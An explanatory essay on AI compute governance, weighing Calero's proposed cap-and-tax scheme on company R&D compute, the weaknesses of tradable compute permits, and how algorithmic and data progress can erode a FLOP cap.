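Calero would apply both a cap and a tax to each company's yearly R&D compute. The cap is for sudden dangers. The tax, which rises as a company approaches the cap, is for harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption that people need time to adapt to.

Calero doesn't give rates, but a schedule might look like this, with compute at $50 million a unit and a cap of 100 units:

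| R&D compute in a year | Tax on each unit in the band |
|---|---|
| First 40 units | None |
| 41 to 70 | 50% ($25 million) |
| 71 to 100 | 200% ($100 million) |
| Above 100 | Not allowed |

A developer using 90 units would pay $4.5 billion for compute and $2.75 billion in tax. Each higher tax rate applies only to the units within its band, so developers would have little reason to stop just below a threshold, although they would still have a reason to split up or relabel their research to avoid the cap.

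Restricting research compute affects models only after a delay, because it works by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. Calero's separate limit on single training runs would work immediately. He would also let a company earn a higher cap by presenting an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. Safety research would then be directly valuable to a laboratory that wanted more compute, but the officials who approve the cases would face great pressure, since each approval could be worth billions of dollars.

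### Why tradable permits fit poorly

Carbon markets let companies trade permits because it doesn't matter who emits a tonne, but it matters a lot who uses compute. If four laboratories each receive permits for 25 units and the leader buys 15 more from the others, total compute is still 100 units, but the leader now has 40 and can train a larger model than it could have without trading. The highest bidder is likely to be the laboratory closest to the next record, which is the most important one to restrain in a slowdown.

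*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to this question. It finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, even if the government sets exchange rates between them based on their expected effects. In a compute market with only a handful of traders, a rich laboratory could also buy up permits to hold back its rivals. And if permits could be saved for later, as many carbon markets allow, a laboratory could use three years' worth on one enormous training run.

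The permit scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade* avoids some of these problems by leaving out training. It covers only the power that companies use to serve customers, because it aims to cut emissions and help smaller companies, and the paper treats a limit on training as harmful to research. Each company's free allowance would rise with the amount of computation it performs. The paper's proof that companies would compute less assumes a fixed allowance, so it doesn't show what would happen if they could get more permits by computing more.

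### What gets past a cap

A cap fixed in FLOP also weakens over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute under the cap triples each year, and the government would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to hold effective compute constant. Those cuts would be very hard to pass, but they are less extreme than a 15-fold annual rise in the taxed price, because a fixed cap already prevents higher spending and cheaper chips from increasing the FLOP used.

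Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute were frozen, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 points of capability a year, a little over half the recent pace of 0.55. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points. The estimate comes from years when laboratories could run as many experiments as they could afford, so a cap that covered experiments might slow progress further.

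One reason to expect a larger slowdown, from Epoch AI, is that some of the most important algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a small training run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times larger. If much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from using a few such ideas at ever larger scale, a limit on the size of training runs would hold back some of that progress too.

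But Epoch AI also suspects that most software progress comes from better data. Laboratories spend billions of dollars on training material, including problems written by experts and simulated tasks for AI agents. A compute cap could count the computation used to generate synthetic data, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from hiring thousands of mathematicians and programmers. If the cap kept a laboratory from spending money on chips, it would have more money to pay them.

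A company-level cap also does not stop ideas from spreading between companies. Calero concedes that published research and spillovers between laboratories might keep the whole field advancing even if each company stayed within its limit, and that the entire field might then need a cap. To set one, governments would have to decide how much research each company, university and startup could do, and lower the total as algorithms improved.
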